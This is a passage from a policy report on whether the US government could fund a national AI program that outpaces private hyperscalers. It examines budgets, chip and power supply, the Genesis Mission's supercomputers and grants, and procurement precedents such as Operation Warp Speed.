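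Berg and Ho estimate in a footnote that pooling the chips would give the project four to five times the compute of the largest single developer, even if it could not speed up the supply of power. Since the compute used in the largest training runs had been growing about fourfold a year, this advantage equals roughly one year of progress, or half of the two-year acceleration in their headline. Much of the rest must come from putting nearly every chip into one run for 100 days. No company does this, because companies need most of their computers to serve customers and test ideas.

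Pooling has drawbacks that the calculation leaves out. Businesses that use AI models would lose them for more than three months, or have only the capacity the project left over. The developers would lose revenue that helps pay for the next round of chips. There would also be less computing capacity for the experiments that, Berg and Ho warn, large training runs depend on. A developer normally increases the size in steps and tests each one to reduce the risk of an expensive failure. A thousandfold increase in two or three years would leave little time for that. Berg and Ho suggest that this kind of problem may partly explain why GPT-4.5, OpenAI's large model of early 2025, took longer and needed much more human effort than expected.

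### The same program in 2026

The four hyperscalers' capital spending is now a larger share of GDP than the Manhattan Project's or NASA's spending was at its peak. The Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget's *U.S. Ran a $2 Trillion Deficit Last Year, We Estimate* (2026) implies a GDP of about $32.3 trillion for fiscal 2026. At the Manhattan Project's peak share of GDP, a program would receive $129 billion that year, and at NASA's it would receive $258 billion. The hyperscalers' 2026 capex of $720 billion to $740 billion equals 2.2% to 2.3% of GDP, nearly six times the Manhattan Project's peak share and almost three times NASA's.

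| Size of program | Cost per year | Share of GDP | Share of the four companies' 2026 capex | Largest training run after three years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project at its peak | $129 billion | 0.4% | 18% | 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| NASA at its peak | $258 billion | 0.8% | 35% | 2.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP |
| Equal to the four hyperscalers | $730 billion | 2.3% | 100% | 6.0 × 10²⁹ FLOP |

The last column applies Berg and Ho's formula to a program that starts buying in 2027, after two more years of falling prices. It assumes that the program's orders do not raise prices. Under these conditions, a NASA-sized program would finish 2029 with about as much compute as Berg and Ho thought possible by the end of 2027. The hyperscalers would meanwhile have bought nearly three times as much, even if their spending never rose above its 2026 level.

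Not all of the $730 billion is comparable. Excluding Amazon's spending outside its cloud division, and an illustrative third for construction abroad, leaves about $420 billion. That still includes buildings and ordinary servers, but it omits every other American buyer of AI chips. It is well above the $230 billion a year that Berg and Ho projected. The gap is likely to widen, because the four companies' capex grew by 84% in a year, while current-dollar GDP grew at an annual rate of 6.2% in the third quarter, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis's *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). If their capex reaches $1 trillion in 2027, matching it will take about 2.9% of GDP.

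A smaller program could still outspend any one developer. The Manhattan share would be more than six times what Anthropic was spending on research compute in early 2026, and nearly twice the $69.8 billion that Anthropic expected to pay under all its commitments in the year after September. So the government would not need $730 billion, at least at first, to build one laboratory with more computers than any rival.

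The advantage from pooling has lasted better than the advantage from spending. Excluding Amazon's warehouses and delivery network, Alphabet spent the most of the four companies in the third quarter, about 28% of their combined capex. A single owner of all four companies' new equipment would therefore have about 3.5 times what Alphabet bought. That is a little less than Berg and Ho's factor of four to five, but it leaves out every smaller buyer and treats Alphabet as using all its capacity itself, when it rents much of it out.

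### Whether the federal budget could hold it

The defense and discretionary figures below come from *The Budget and Economic Outlook* (2026), published in February by the Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which makes budget projections for Congress. Discretionary spending is the part that Congress sets each year through appropriations, unlike benefits such as Social Security, which the government pays automatically under existing law. The totals for spending, revenue, the deficit and interest are the Treasury's final numbers for fiscal 2026, as reported in *U.S. debt interest payments hit $3 billion a day* (Ma, 2026). The research figure is a round number for a typical recent year.

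| Federal total, fiscal 2026 | Amount | $730 billion in proportion |
|---|---|---|
| All spending | $7.4 trillion | 10% |
| Revenue | $5.4 trillion | 14% |
| Discretionary spending | $1.88 trillion | 39% |
| Defense (discretionary) | $885 billion | 82% |
| Research and development | about $200 billion | 3.7 times |
| Deficit | $1.99 trillion | 37% |
| Net interest | $1.05 trillion | 70% |

Matching the hyperscalers' spending would cost a tenth of the federal budget, while the Manhattan Project took 1% and Apollo 2.2%. If the Treasury borrowed the full amount, the deficit would rise to about $2.7 trillion, or 8.4% of GDP.

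The US has taken on larger expenses before. Defense spending rose from about 5% of GDP in 1950 to about 14% in 1953 because of the Korean War, an increase four times as large as an AI program would need to match the hyperscalers. The pandemic deficits of 2020 and 2021 each exceeded $2.7 trillion. Discretionary spending was 5.9% of GDP in 2026, the lowest share since 1962, compared with an average of 7.8% over the past 50 years. A program as large as the hyperscalers' capex would raise it to about 8.2%, which is high for recent years but normal for much of the Cold War.

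Recent politics also offers some support. Congress used reconciliation to fund defense in 2025 and used it again in June 2026 to provide $70 billion for border security and immigration enforcement. In April 2026, the White House's *Fiscal Year 2027 Topline Fact Sheet* requested $1.5 trillion for defense, $445 billion more than the year before. Some of the money was for AI. The increase would be the largest since the Korean War, according to *Understanding the President's FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, an analysis by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. If a president can request a $445 billion increase in one year without a major war against another great power, $730 billion for something that officials compare to the atomic bomb is not absurd.

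But Congress has so far refused much of that request. The administration wanted $350 billion of the $1.5 trillion to come through reconciliation, for munitions, drones, AI infrastructure and a larger defense industry. Republicans and Democrats both objected. Mitch McConnell, the Republican who chairs the Senate's defense spending panel, said regular appropriations were the right way to fund the military. His Democratic counterpart, Chris Coons, said the request "defies the bounds of what is needed" (quoted in Arms Control Association, *Costs Soar in $1.45 Trillion Defense Request*). By June, Senate appropriators doubted that a second defense reconciliation bill would pass (Novelly 2026, *‘A terrible risk’*). President Trump renewed his call for the money on November 12, but it was unclear whether enough Republicans would vote for it (Rainey 2026, *Trump Renews Call for $350 Billion Defense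 Package*).

A week later Mike Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, said the $350 billion bill was "not going to happen", according to Newsroom America's *Senate appropriators unveil $1.1T Pentagon spending bill* (2026). He said any smaller bill would have to cover the shortfall that Venezuela and Iran had created in the defense budget. The Senate's own bill, summarized in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027*, moves nearly $69 billion of the requested items, about a fifth of the $350 billion, into the regular defense budget. It prioritizes munitions, drones and missile defense. The fighting in 2026 created costs that had to be paid before anything new, even though war is the usual reason for thinking that Congress would provide the money.

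Even the budget request for government-owned AI computers was small. The Defence Blog's *Defense-wide budget reveals $4.2B request to build U.S. Military’s own AI infrastructure* describes a program called Sovereign Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure, under which the Pentagon would own data centers and chips instead of renting from cloud companies. The $4.2 billion would cover less than two days of the hyperscalers' capital spending.

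Money that Congress approves would also take years to spend. In its analysis of the president's budget, CBO estimated that the Pentagon would spend $15 billion of the $350 billion in fiscal 2027, $102 billion in 2028, $113 billion in 2029, and the rest into the 2030s. The four companies spend about as much on capex in a week as the Pentagon would spend in that first year. An AI program might spend its money faster than one that funds shipyards and munitions plants, since it would mostly buy finished equipment.

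The average interest rate on federal debt has more than doubled since 2021, Ma reported, and the yield on ten-year Treasury bonds is above 5%, compared with the 4.1% CBO had expected for 2026. At 5%, each year of borrowing $730 billion would add about $36 billion to the annual interest bill, and three years of borrowing would add about $110 billion. The budget could absorb that, but investors might also demand higher rates on everything else the government borrows. About a third of the publicly held debt, more than $10 trillion, comes due within 12 months. If the program raised the rate on that $10 trillion by half a percentage point, the Treasury would pay another $50 billion a year, more than the interest on the program's own first-year debt.

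Low discretionary spending also doesn't necessarily mean the budget has room for such a program, because spending on benefits and interest has grown. Interest averaged 2.1% of GDP over the past 50 years and now exceeds 3%, while spending on the main health programs has grown from 3.5% to 6%. Total federal spending is already about two percentage points of GDP above its average, and a program that matched the hyperscalers' spending would add about two more. Congress would also have to keep funding the program, because chips wear out or become outdated within a few years. The Congressional Research Service found that funding rose rapidly and then fell rapidly in all three of the programs it compared.

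The energy program may be the closest precedent. Energy research had several conflicting goals, and its products needed private customers to succeed, although President Carter called the effort "the moral equivalent of war". Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to back large plants that industry thought too risky, and closed it in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support. AI also has many purposes and mostly private customers. Congress paid for the bomb and the Moon landings, which no company would have funded, but investors are already paying for AI. A member of Congress could reasonably ask why taxpayers should fund the same work. Distrust of the companies is a reason to regulate or control them at least as much as a reason to outspend them.

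The Manhattan share is less than the roughly $150 billion that Congress added for defense in one bill in 2025, and Congress could probably approve it if the president pushed hard for it. A sum equal to the hyperscalers' capital spending has precedents only in major wars and the pandemic. In late 2026, a request for half as much was failing in a Congress controlled by the president's own party.

### What extra money buys when suppliers are already busy

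Even if Congress voted the money, the program would have to order the same chips as everyone else, and a handful of companies control the supply. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the most advanced AI processors, and SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make almost all the high-bandwidth memory they use. GE Vernova, Siemens Energy and Mitsubishi Heavy Industries make most of the world's large gas turbines, and by late 2025 GE Vernova had almost sold out of turbines for delivery before 2029. Finished data centers are also scarce, as Microsoft found in October.

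Suppose suppliers can deliver only $730 billion of equipment, at 2026 prices, in a given year, and private buyers spend $730 billion whatever the price. If a NASA-sized program spends another $258 billion, buyers are offering $988 billion for the same equipment, so prices rise by 35%. The government gets 26% of the machines, which would have cost $191 billion at 2026 prices, and private buyers get 26% fewer than they expected. If the program instead spends $730 billion, prices double and each side gets half the machines.

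Real markets are less rigid. Suppliers can add shifts and run factories harder, and some private buyers would drop out as prices rose, leaving more for the government. But much of the equipment is already under contract, as Alphabet's purchase commitments show. A new buyer would have to bid for the rest, and its price could rise by much more than 35%.

If the program's purpose were to get ahead of private developers, buying chips could still be worthwhile at higher prices, because each chip it took from them would add one to the government's supply and subtract one from theirs. But outbidding them would be expensive, and much of the extra money would become profit for Nvidia, TSMC and the memory makers. The Manhattan Project relied on priority ratings as well as money. A DX rating would give an AI program the same advantage, and suppliers may not charge more for rated orders than for ordinary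 ones. However, the rating would not increase the supply of chips, and the government can give a rated order to Nvidia but not to a factory in Taiwan or South Korea.

The pattern is the same for electricity. Berg and Ho think a national project could find 7.4 GW without much trouble, though power plants of more than 3 GW have historically taken about five years to build. They point to 8.8 GW of gas-fired capacity planned for 2027, which would cost about $8 billion, far less than the chips. The government could also speed up the large data-center sites planned at Abilene, Texas, and Homer City, Pennsylvania, and take electricity from nearby plants under the Defense Production Act. But they note that much of the new gas capacity was meant for data centers anyway. In either case the project would mostly take power from other users, so its advantage would come from its legal authority to do that,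 much more than from its budget.

Over a longer period, money can increase supply. Turbine makers expanded for a boom around 2000 and had idle factories when it ended, so they are now cautious about expanding again. The government could promise to buy any turbines that private customers later canceled. It could make similar guarantees for memory plants and transformer factories, or pay for transmission lines that no single data-center owner would build alone. This would resemble Hanford and Oak Ridge, where the Army built a new industry. The expansion would take years, and hyperscalers could buy much of the extra output unless the government reserved it.

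More equipment would speed up research only as far as the work can be divided. Levin and Maas call this the "surface area" of a problem. They argue that even 40% of GDP in 1932 would probably not have produced an atomic bomb by 1935, because physicists did not yet know which problems to give the engineers. The Pentagon's research agency made a similar mistake with AI. From 1983 to 1993, it spent about $100 million a year on the Strategic Computing Initiative, pursuing what people would now call AGI long before anyone knew how to build it. Developers in 2026 have a much better idea of how to turn compute into stronger models, so a large program would be less risky. But they still have to run many experiments in sequence, and doubling the budget does not halve the time those take.

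A war over Taiwan is the emergency most likely to persuade Congress to fund such a program, since it would pose the kind of threat that led lawmakers to release money in 1941 and 1950. It would probably also stop shipments from the factories that make the chips. Berg and Ho raise this possibility and note that Nvidia might then be unable to supply the hardware their estimate requires. The government would have a far larger budget but few new chips to buy, and its quickest way to get more compute would be to take over machines that private companies had already installed.

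## The Genesis Mission: federal AI money and national-laboratory computers

On November 24, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order launching the Genesis Mission, which he described as a national effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The order itself provided no funding. Over the next year, the Department of Energy, which leads the mission, announced several hundred million dollars in research awards and brought one new AI supercomputer into service. This record is the best available evidence of how the US government follows through after comparing an AI program to the Manhattan Project.

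### AI for science

The mission's goal is to double the productivity and impact of American science within a decade, according to the Department of Energy's *FACT SHEET* (2026). The department plans to connect the supercomputers, experimental facilities and datasets of its 17 national laboratories in one system, the American Science and Security Platform. Researchers would use it to train models on scientific data and to run AI agents that plan and test experiments. The mission's stated purposes do not include training a general model to compete with those of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind.

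In its 2026 announcements, the Department of Energy uses "Super Intelligence", or SI, to mean AI, not superintelligence in Aschenbrenner's sense. It calls an ordinary cluster of AI chips an "SI supercomputer". A frontier developer would regard the department's projects described here as applications of AI. Prometheus, one of the largest, applies AI to the design, licensing and construction of nuclear plants, with Idaho National Laboratory leading 32 partners. GridFM 2.0 is meant to simulate up to a billion electric-grid scenarios in a day. The department's partners have also trained an open model on 1.5 million physics papers and then adjusted it with 100,000 papers on fusion, as gentic.news reported in May 2026.

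### Grants and commitments

Within three weeks of the order, in December 2025, the department announced the first money, $320 million for AI projects, mostly at its own laboratories, including $30 million for Argonne National Laboratory near Chicago (Zhang, 2025, *Genesis Mission Starting to Take Shape*). It could move that fast because it was giving money Congress had already provided to laboratories it already funded.

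A wider call followed in March 2026, offering $293 million for work on 21 scientific challenges. It drew more than 5,000 submissions in six weeks, twice as many as any comparable call in the Department of Energy's history. By October the mission had 297 projects at 369 institutions. The department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards* (2026) describes the last batch, which included twelve large "Phase II" projects. Graham's *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (2026) reports that these twelve share $159 million, or about $13 million each. Some of that may come from the $293 million, so adding the two sums could count the same money twice.

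Officials also quote much larger figures. At a summit in July 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, spoke of more than $5 billion in federal commitments (Burt 2026, *DoE Fires The $5 Billion Starter Gun For Its AI-Targeted Genesis Mission*). The announced grants account for only a small part of this. The rest presumably includes computers, payments due in later years and related work at the 20 participating federal agencies, which might have funded some of it anyway. Even $5 billion of entirely new money would equal only a little over two days of capex by the four hyperscalers.

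The department also counts $2.5 billion in tools and computing, mostly contributed in kind, from the companies and universities in its Genesis Mission Consortium. Microsoft's $60 million contribution consists of $40 million in cloud and AI credits for researchers over three years and $20 million in engineering help. Burt calls it "a mere drop in the bucket" and suggests that Microsoft wants to be well placed as the program grows. A scientist who builds a project on one company's cloud may well keep paying for it after the credits run out.

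### The fiscal 2027 request

In April 2026 the administration asked for the mission's first dedicated budget, $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum. The office had received no funding in fiscal 2026. The money would help buy and run "multiple AI supercomputers" at Argonne and Oak Ridge, according to the Department of Energy's *Artificial Intelligence and Quantum FY 2027 Congressional Justification*. The two laboratories had announced seven such machines between them.

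The administration proposed to pay for this by transferring unspent funds from the 2021 infrastructure law instead of asking Congress for new money, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026). The same transfer would have put $3.5 billion, nearly three times as much, into keeping power plants open and adding or upgrading 9 to 13 GW of capacity. Private data centers would use some of that electricity, so the larger part of the transfer might have helped private companies expand more than it helped the laboratories.

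At the same time, the administration asked to cut the department's Office of Science, the largest federal supporter of basic physical science, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The $1.11 billion cut is almost as large as the budget requested for the new AI office. Biological and environmental research would have lost more than half its funding. The department's nuclear weapons work would have gained $7.1 billion, about six times the request for the AI office.

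The House Appropriations Committee disagreed on both science and AI. Its bill, approved on April 22, would give the Office of Science $8.53 billion, slightly more than in 2026. But the bill left out the transfer from the infrastructure law, so the new office would not get the $1.2 billion. Committee members may have objected to the source of the money more than to the computers.

The mission has since remained part of the wider argument over science budgets. In a November interview, Darío Gil, the under secretary who runs it, disputed reports that his office was diverting research funds to Genesis (Zhang, 2026, *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In*). The April request explains why scientists were suspicious, whether or not his office diverted existing grants.

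### What the continuing resolution blocks

Congress had not passed the energy spending bill by early December 2026, more than two months into the fiscal year. House members were preparing amendments on data centers in June (Picon, 2026, *Energy-Water, other spending bills on tap*), but by late July appropriators were stuck on the full-year bills (Picon, 2026, *Energy, enviro spending work teeters in the Senate*). The Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) did not release the last of its bills until November 16. Agencies have been running on a continuing resolution instead.

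On December 8, House appropriators proposed extending that stopgap from December 11 to March 19, 2027, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026). The plan would provide full-year money for only two of the twelve regular spending bills, those for Congress and for military construction and veterans, according to the House Appropriations Committee's *Committee Releases Bipartisan Measure to Keep Government Open* (2026). Programs covered by the energy bill would remain on stopgap funding.

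The AI office had no fiscal 2026 funding for a stopgap to continue, and the usual ban on new programs would also apply to it. The department can continue existing Genesis research, which is funded through programs that had money in 2026, but it cannot start spending a $1.2 billion budget that Congress has not approved. If the stopgap runs to March 19, the office will have gone 170 days of the fiscal year without that budget. The hyperscalers would spend about $390 billion in that time at their third-quarter rate.

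For the scientists, the same delay is useful. It keeps the Office of Science at roughly its 2026 level and holds off the cut.

Congress can write exceptions into a stopgap when it considers something urgent. The December text has several, including more than $21 billion for two classes of Navy submarine and new flexibility for NASA's lunar program. Lawmakers could make a similar exception for AI computers, but they would first have to agree on the money, and the House committee has already declined the only source the administration offered.

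### The laboratory machines

The department announced its main AI machines in October 2025, a month before the executive order. Nvidia and the cloud company Oracle agreed to supply Equinox and Solstice at Argonne. The chipmaker AMD and Hewlett Packard Enterprise agreed to supply Lux and Discovery at Oak Ridge, as described in the laboratory's *ORNL, AMD and HPE to deliver DOE's newest AI supercomputers* (2025). Argonne also announced three smaller Nvidia machines: Tara, Minerva and Janus.

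Comparing these computers with private clusters takes care, because vendors quote speed in whichever number format gives the most impressive figure. Simulations of weather or nuclear explosions usually need 64-bit numbers, which carry about 16 significant digits. Developers can train AI models with 8-bit numbers, and a chip can do many more 8-bit calculations each second. According to Oak Ridge National Laboratory, Lux reaches 0.317 exaflops (billion billion operations a second) in 64-bit arithmetic, 20 exaflops in 8-bit and 40 in 4-bit.

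A fairer unit is the H100-equivalent, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same processing power. An H100 performs about 1.98 petaflops (million billion operations a second) in 8-bit arithmetic, and each of Lux's 4,000 or so AMD chips performs 5:

4,000 × 5 ÷ 1.98 ≈ 10,000 H100-equivalents

Nvidia advertises 2,200 exaflops for Solstice and Equinox together, or 20 petaflops for each of their 110,000 chips. That figure assumes 4-bit arithmetic and a shortcut that skips zeros. In 8-bit arithmetic without that shortcut, each chip delivers about 5 petaflops, or 2.5 H100-equivalents.

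| Machine | AI chips | H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lux (Oak Ridge) | over 4,000 AMD MI355X | 10,000 | 8 MW | running |
| Equinox (Argonne) | 10,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 25,000 | 18 MW | due in 2026 |
| Solstice (Argonne), first plan | 100,000 Nvidia Blackwell | 250,000 | 180 MW | no firm date |
| Discovery (Oak Ridge) | no count announced in 2025 | | | due in 2028 |
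| El Capitan (Livermore) | 44,000 AMD MI300A | 44,000 | 30 MW | running since 2024 |
| Colossus (SpaceX) | 200,000 Nvidia, early 2025 | 200,000 | 300 MW | running |
| Project Rainier (Amazon) | nearly 500,000 Trainium2, October 2025 | 330,000 | | running |
| Colossus 2 (SpaceX), first phase | 550,000 Nvidia Blackwell, as planned in 2025 | 1.4 million | 1,000 MW | planned for 2026 |

The power figures for Lux, Equinox and Solstice are estimates based on the typical consumption of servers with the same chips. Most of the private figures are old. For example, Anthropic was already using Rainier in the month the Energy Department announced its machines, and Amazon has kept adding chips since.

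Lux is therefore about a twentieth the size that the first Colossus was in early 2025, and about a thirtieth the size that Rainier was in October 2025. If Equinox arrives as planned, it will be larger than Lux but still small by private standards. Solstice is the only machine on the list that approaches the size of a leading private cluster.

Its plans have also grown. By May 2026, gentic.news reported, Energy Secretary Chris Wright was describing a Solstice with 100,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 5,000 exaflops. The exaflops figure again refers to 4-bit arithmetic. Based on Nvidia's specifications, such a machine would be equivalent to roughly 400,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic or 900,000 in 8-bit. That would be a very large machine, but even the higher number is below the first phase of Colossus 2.

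### Delivery dates

The department first expected Lux early in 2026. By the middle of the year, StorageReview's *AMD's Lux Becomes the First Genesis Mission Supercomputer* gave October as the date funded projects would start using it. In November it entered the Top500, a twice-yearly ranking of supercomputers by 64-bit speed, in 14th place. The department counts this as a success because Lux came online less than a year after the mission's launch. That is very quick for a federal machine. Oak Ridge's earlier flagship, Frontier, took almost four years from its contract announcement in May 2019 to full user operation in April 2023. But xAI, now part of SpaceX, installed the first 100,000 chips of Colossus in about four months in 2024.

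In *Argonne expands nation's AI infrastructure with powerful new supercomputers and public-private partnerships*, Argonne National Laboratory promised the Equinox supercomputer for 2026 and said construction would start immediately. Engineers were installing it in May, but in its November fact sheet the department credits the mission with deploying only its first AI supercomputer, Lux, so Equinox was probably not in full service by then.

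Solstice is harder to assess. It "will be the largest AI supercomputer in the DOE's lab complex", according to the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle*, but the department gave no delivery date. Glenn Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist who keeps public notes on such systems, found it unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be located and what exactly it was for. Nvidia says it will be at Argonne. The question of payment matters because 100,000 Blackwell chips with their servers would cost roughly $4 billion, more than three times the AI office's whole request.

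### Who pays and what the vendors get

Lux and Discovery are part of a $1 billion deal between AMD and the department (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). The deal uses both public and private money. The laboratory normally buys a supercomputer through a competition that takes years, and gets all of the machine's computing time. It got Lux sooner by letting the vendor pay for part of the machine and use part of it.

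Lux offers 3.5 million node-hours a year, where a node is a server with eight AI chips. Half go to the Genesis Mission and half to paying users. AMD uses some of the paid half to develop and test its own products. AMD can also bring in other customers, who must buy at least 175,000 node-hours over six months, the equivalent of 40 servers running continuously. Lockwood understands that AMD pays the laboratory close to cost for the node-hours it uses. He also noticed that Oracle, which was part of the original plan for Lux, disappeared from official descriptions around the start of 2026.

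AMD gets a large test site, with expert staff who will find the faults in its chips and software. It also gets a public demonstration that its chips can do work for which most buyers choose Nvidia. For the government, the price of this arrangement is half the machine:

1.75 million node-hours ÷ 8,760 hours in a year ≈ 200 servers, or 1,600 chips

Genesis scientists therefore have constant use of about 4,000 H100-equivalents on the mission's first supercomputer. If they used all of them for one 100-day training run, at the 40% utilization that Berg and Ho assumed, they would get about 2.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. That is slightly more than OpenAI used to train GPT-4 in 2023 or earlier.

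The original Solstice could do about 60 times as much in the same time, 1.7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or roughly four times what xAI used for Grok 3. So the government could own a machine capable of training a strong general model if it finished Solstice and kept all of it. To train the model, it would have to turn away all other users for three months. If the vendors held half the time, as at Lux, it would also need their consent.

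### The public share of AI computing

Governments and universities used to own most of the world's large AI computers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), by Konstantin Pilz and colleagues at Epoch AI, covers about 500 machines built since 2019, each with at least 1% of the power of the largest AI supercomputer of its day. Companies owned about 40% of these machines' total computing power in 2019 and about 80% in early 2025. The share owned by governments and universities fell from about 60% to below 20%.

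The best public machines became about 1.9 times as powerful each year, while the best private ones became 2.7 times as powerful. At those rates, the ratio between them doubles every two years. El Capitan, the Livermore machine on which the government simulates nuclear weapons, was the most powerful public system in the data and had 22% of Colossus's computing power.

The dataset covers only 10% to 20% of the world's AI computing, and its totals are global, although about three-quarters of the computing power it recorded was in the United States. Companies don't disclose all their clusters, and governments have secret ones. Counting the missing clusters is unlikely to reverse the trend, since a secret federal machine large enough to do so would need a few hundred megawatts and a noticeable share of Nvidia's output. The private share has very probably risen since early 2025, because the four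 hyperscalers alone have since spent far more on new capacity than the Energy Department has spent on computers in its history.

### The Pentagon and the research resource

The Energy Department accounts for only part of the federal effort. The Pentagon requested $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems in fiscal 2026, the first year they had their own budget line. Most of this was for vehicles, including $9.4 billion for uncrewed aircraft, while about $1.2 billion was for software that works across different kinds of vehicle. For fiscal 2027, the Pentagon also requested $4.2 billion for its own data centers and chips. It buys access to commercial models too, and in July 2025 it signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI.

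University researchers have a separate program, the National AI Research Resource, which was meant to give them computers and data that only companies could otherwise afford. The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress set up in 2018, proposed it. Congress then ordered a task force to plan it, and in January 2023 the task force recommended spending $2.6 billion over six years. The National Science Foundation opened a pilot a year later with ten other agencies and 25 companies and nonprofits. The pilot depended heavily on donations, including $30 million of computing and software from Nvidia and $20 million of cloud credits from Microsoft.

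Congress never appropriated the $2.6 billion. Bills to make the resource permanent, first introduced in 2023, had not passed by the end of 2025. In 2025 the foundation invited bids to run a permanent operations center for up to $35 million over five years. That is up to $7 million a year, compared with the $433 million a year the task force wanted, though the center's budget covers running the program, not buying computers. The program went from a commission's proposal to a pilot in about three years, but three years after the task force reported, it still had no large appropriation.

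| Federal AI money | Amount | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon autonomy, fiscal 2026 | $13.4 billion | requested |
| Pentagon data centers and chips, fiscal 2027 | $4.2 billion | requested |
| Civilian AI research, all agencies | about $3 billion a year | recent level |
| Energy Department AI office, fiscal 2027 | $1.2 billion | requested, not in the House bill |
| Research resource operations center | $7 million a year | maximum offered |

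A generous total for federal AI funding is about $22 billion. It mixes two fiscal years, counts requests as if Congress had granted them, and leaves out whatever the intelligence agencies spend in secret. The hyperscalers spend that much on capital expenditure in nine or ten days. Without the Pentagon's autonomous vehicles and their software, which have little to do with training models, the total is about $8.4 billion, less than half of Anthropic's annualized spending on research compute in early 2026.

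### Far behind, or aiming at something else

By these numbers, the government is far behind private developers and falling further behind. Its first Genesis machine gives scientists as much computing as a leading developer had several years ago, its largest planned machine has no clear funding, and its new AI office has no budget. The president compared the mission with the Manhattan Project, but the lack of spending on that scale suggests the comparison was rhetoric.

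A defender of the mission can answer that it never set out to compete with private developers, and that a national laboratory can use the best general model without training it. In 2025, OpenAI installed a model on Venado, a Los Alamos supercomputer, for weapons scientists at three laboratories. The government got a frontier model inside a classified network without paying to develop it. Fine-tuning such a model on specialized data takes far less compute than training one from scratch.

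The laboratories also have data that companies can't buy. They hold the results of more than a thousand nuclear tests, and their X-ray sources, neutron sources and fusion experiments produce data found nowhere else. Companies need the government's permission to train a model on classified data. Lux's security controls allow work with export-controlled data, and Oak Ridge plans to extend them to some weapons technology and to medical records. Lux's chips are also good at 64-bit arithmetic, which matters to scientists who want to run a simulation and train a model on the results in the same place, but has little value to a developer who only wants to train a language model.

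The mission also needs a different kind of machine because its projects share access. A frontier developer wants as many chips as possible working on one problem, but the mission has 297 projects, and a single run that took over the platform for 100 days would stop all the other projects.

This defense is convincing about the mission's purpose, and it explains why there is no Genesis model to compare with Claude or GPT, but it explains the budget less well. If every project took an equal share of the mission's half of Lux, each would have about 13 H100-equivalents, which many university departments could afford. Some projects need little computing and others can use older laboratory machines, but 13 H100-equivalents per project is still a small addition for a program that is supposed to double the output of American science. The same budget also asks for a 13% cut to the government's main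 science office, which a government that had deliberately chosen science over size would have little reason to request.

Which of the two readings is right depends partly on whether specialist or general AI models do better science. If specialist models trained on laboratory data do best, the government has the scarce data and can succeed with modest computers. If general models become better than specialist ones at designing experiments and interpreting results, the laboratories will mostly be customers of the frontier developers, with valuable data to trade. The mission is ready for the second outcome because consortium members are already supplying tools and computing worth more than twice the AI office's requested budget.

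Genesis is good evidence about whether the government has the political will to lead in AI, but weaker evidence about whether it has the ability, because nobody in government tried to build a frontier model and failed. The president gave AI his highest historical comparison, but his own budget then offered it $1.2 billion of leftover money, and a House committee run by his party left out even that. Gil said in June that for the mission to last, Congress would have to appropriate more for research and pass a bipartisan law to establish it, according to Axios' *Meet the official quietly leading Trump's science and tech push* (2026). Without such a law, the mission rests on an executive order that the next president can revoke.

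## How fast public money moves: Operation Warp Speed, the CHIPS Act and the Pentagon's cloud contract

Operation Warp Speed, the CHIPS Act and the Pentagon's cloud contract are better evidence than the Genesis Mission of how fast a well-funded federal program could move, because each had high-level backing and billions of dollars. In 2020 the government went from requesting vaccine money to giving the first shots in under ten months. The government took more than four years to get from the first semiconductor subsidy bill to the first signed award, and more than five to buy cloud computing for the armed forces.

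| | Operation Warp Speed | CHIPS Act factories | Pentagon cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| First proposal | February 2020 | June 2020 | September 2017 |
| Funding law | March 2020 | August 2022 | none needed (regular budget) |
| First contract | March 2020 | September 2024 | October 2019 (later canceled), then December 2022 |
| First delivery | December 2020 | June 2025 | 2023 |
| Slowest steps | clinical trials and manufacturing | Congress (26 months), award reviews (25 months) | first competition (25 months), lawsuit (20 months) |

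### Operation Warp Speed

The White House requested emergency funding on February 24, 2020, and President Trump signed an $8.3 billion law eleven days later. The CARES Act, a relief package of more than $2 trillion, followed on March 27. Both laws included money to develop and buy vaccines, according to the Government Accountability Office's audit *COVID-19* (2020).

The money moved quickly partly because it went to an office that already existed. The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA), part of the health department, had spent more than a decade paying drug companies to prepare for epidemics and biological attacks. By the end of March, BARDA had agreed to put $456 million into Johnson & Johnson's vaccine, and in April it backed Moderna's too. The administration did not announce Operation Warp Speed, a partnership between the health department and the Pentagon,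 until May 15. Transparency International's *COVID-19 Vaccine Contract Data* dates AstraZeneca's agreement to May 20. For other vaccine orders, the Pentagon used an umbrella agreement it had signed with a contract manager in April 2016.

Operation Warp Speed officials avoided the Federal Acquisition Regulation for most of the money. By mid-October 2020 they had committed at least $8 billion to vaccine companies through other transaction agreements and about $2 billion through ordinary contracts. The other transaction agreements let them negotiate each company's terms separately, including who would own the resulting inventions. BARDA also reserved factory space through two deals worth nearly $900 million. It skipped competition to avoid procurement delays, according to Pink Sheet's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*.

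This speed had drawbacks. Emergent BioSolutions, which received the larger of the two deals, contaminated up to 15 million Johnson & Johnson doses at its Baltimore factory, and its government contract ended in November 2021. GAO had warned that other transaction agreements reduce transparency and accountability.

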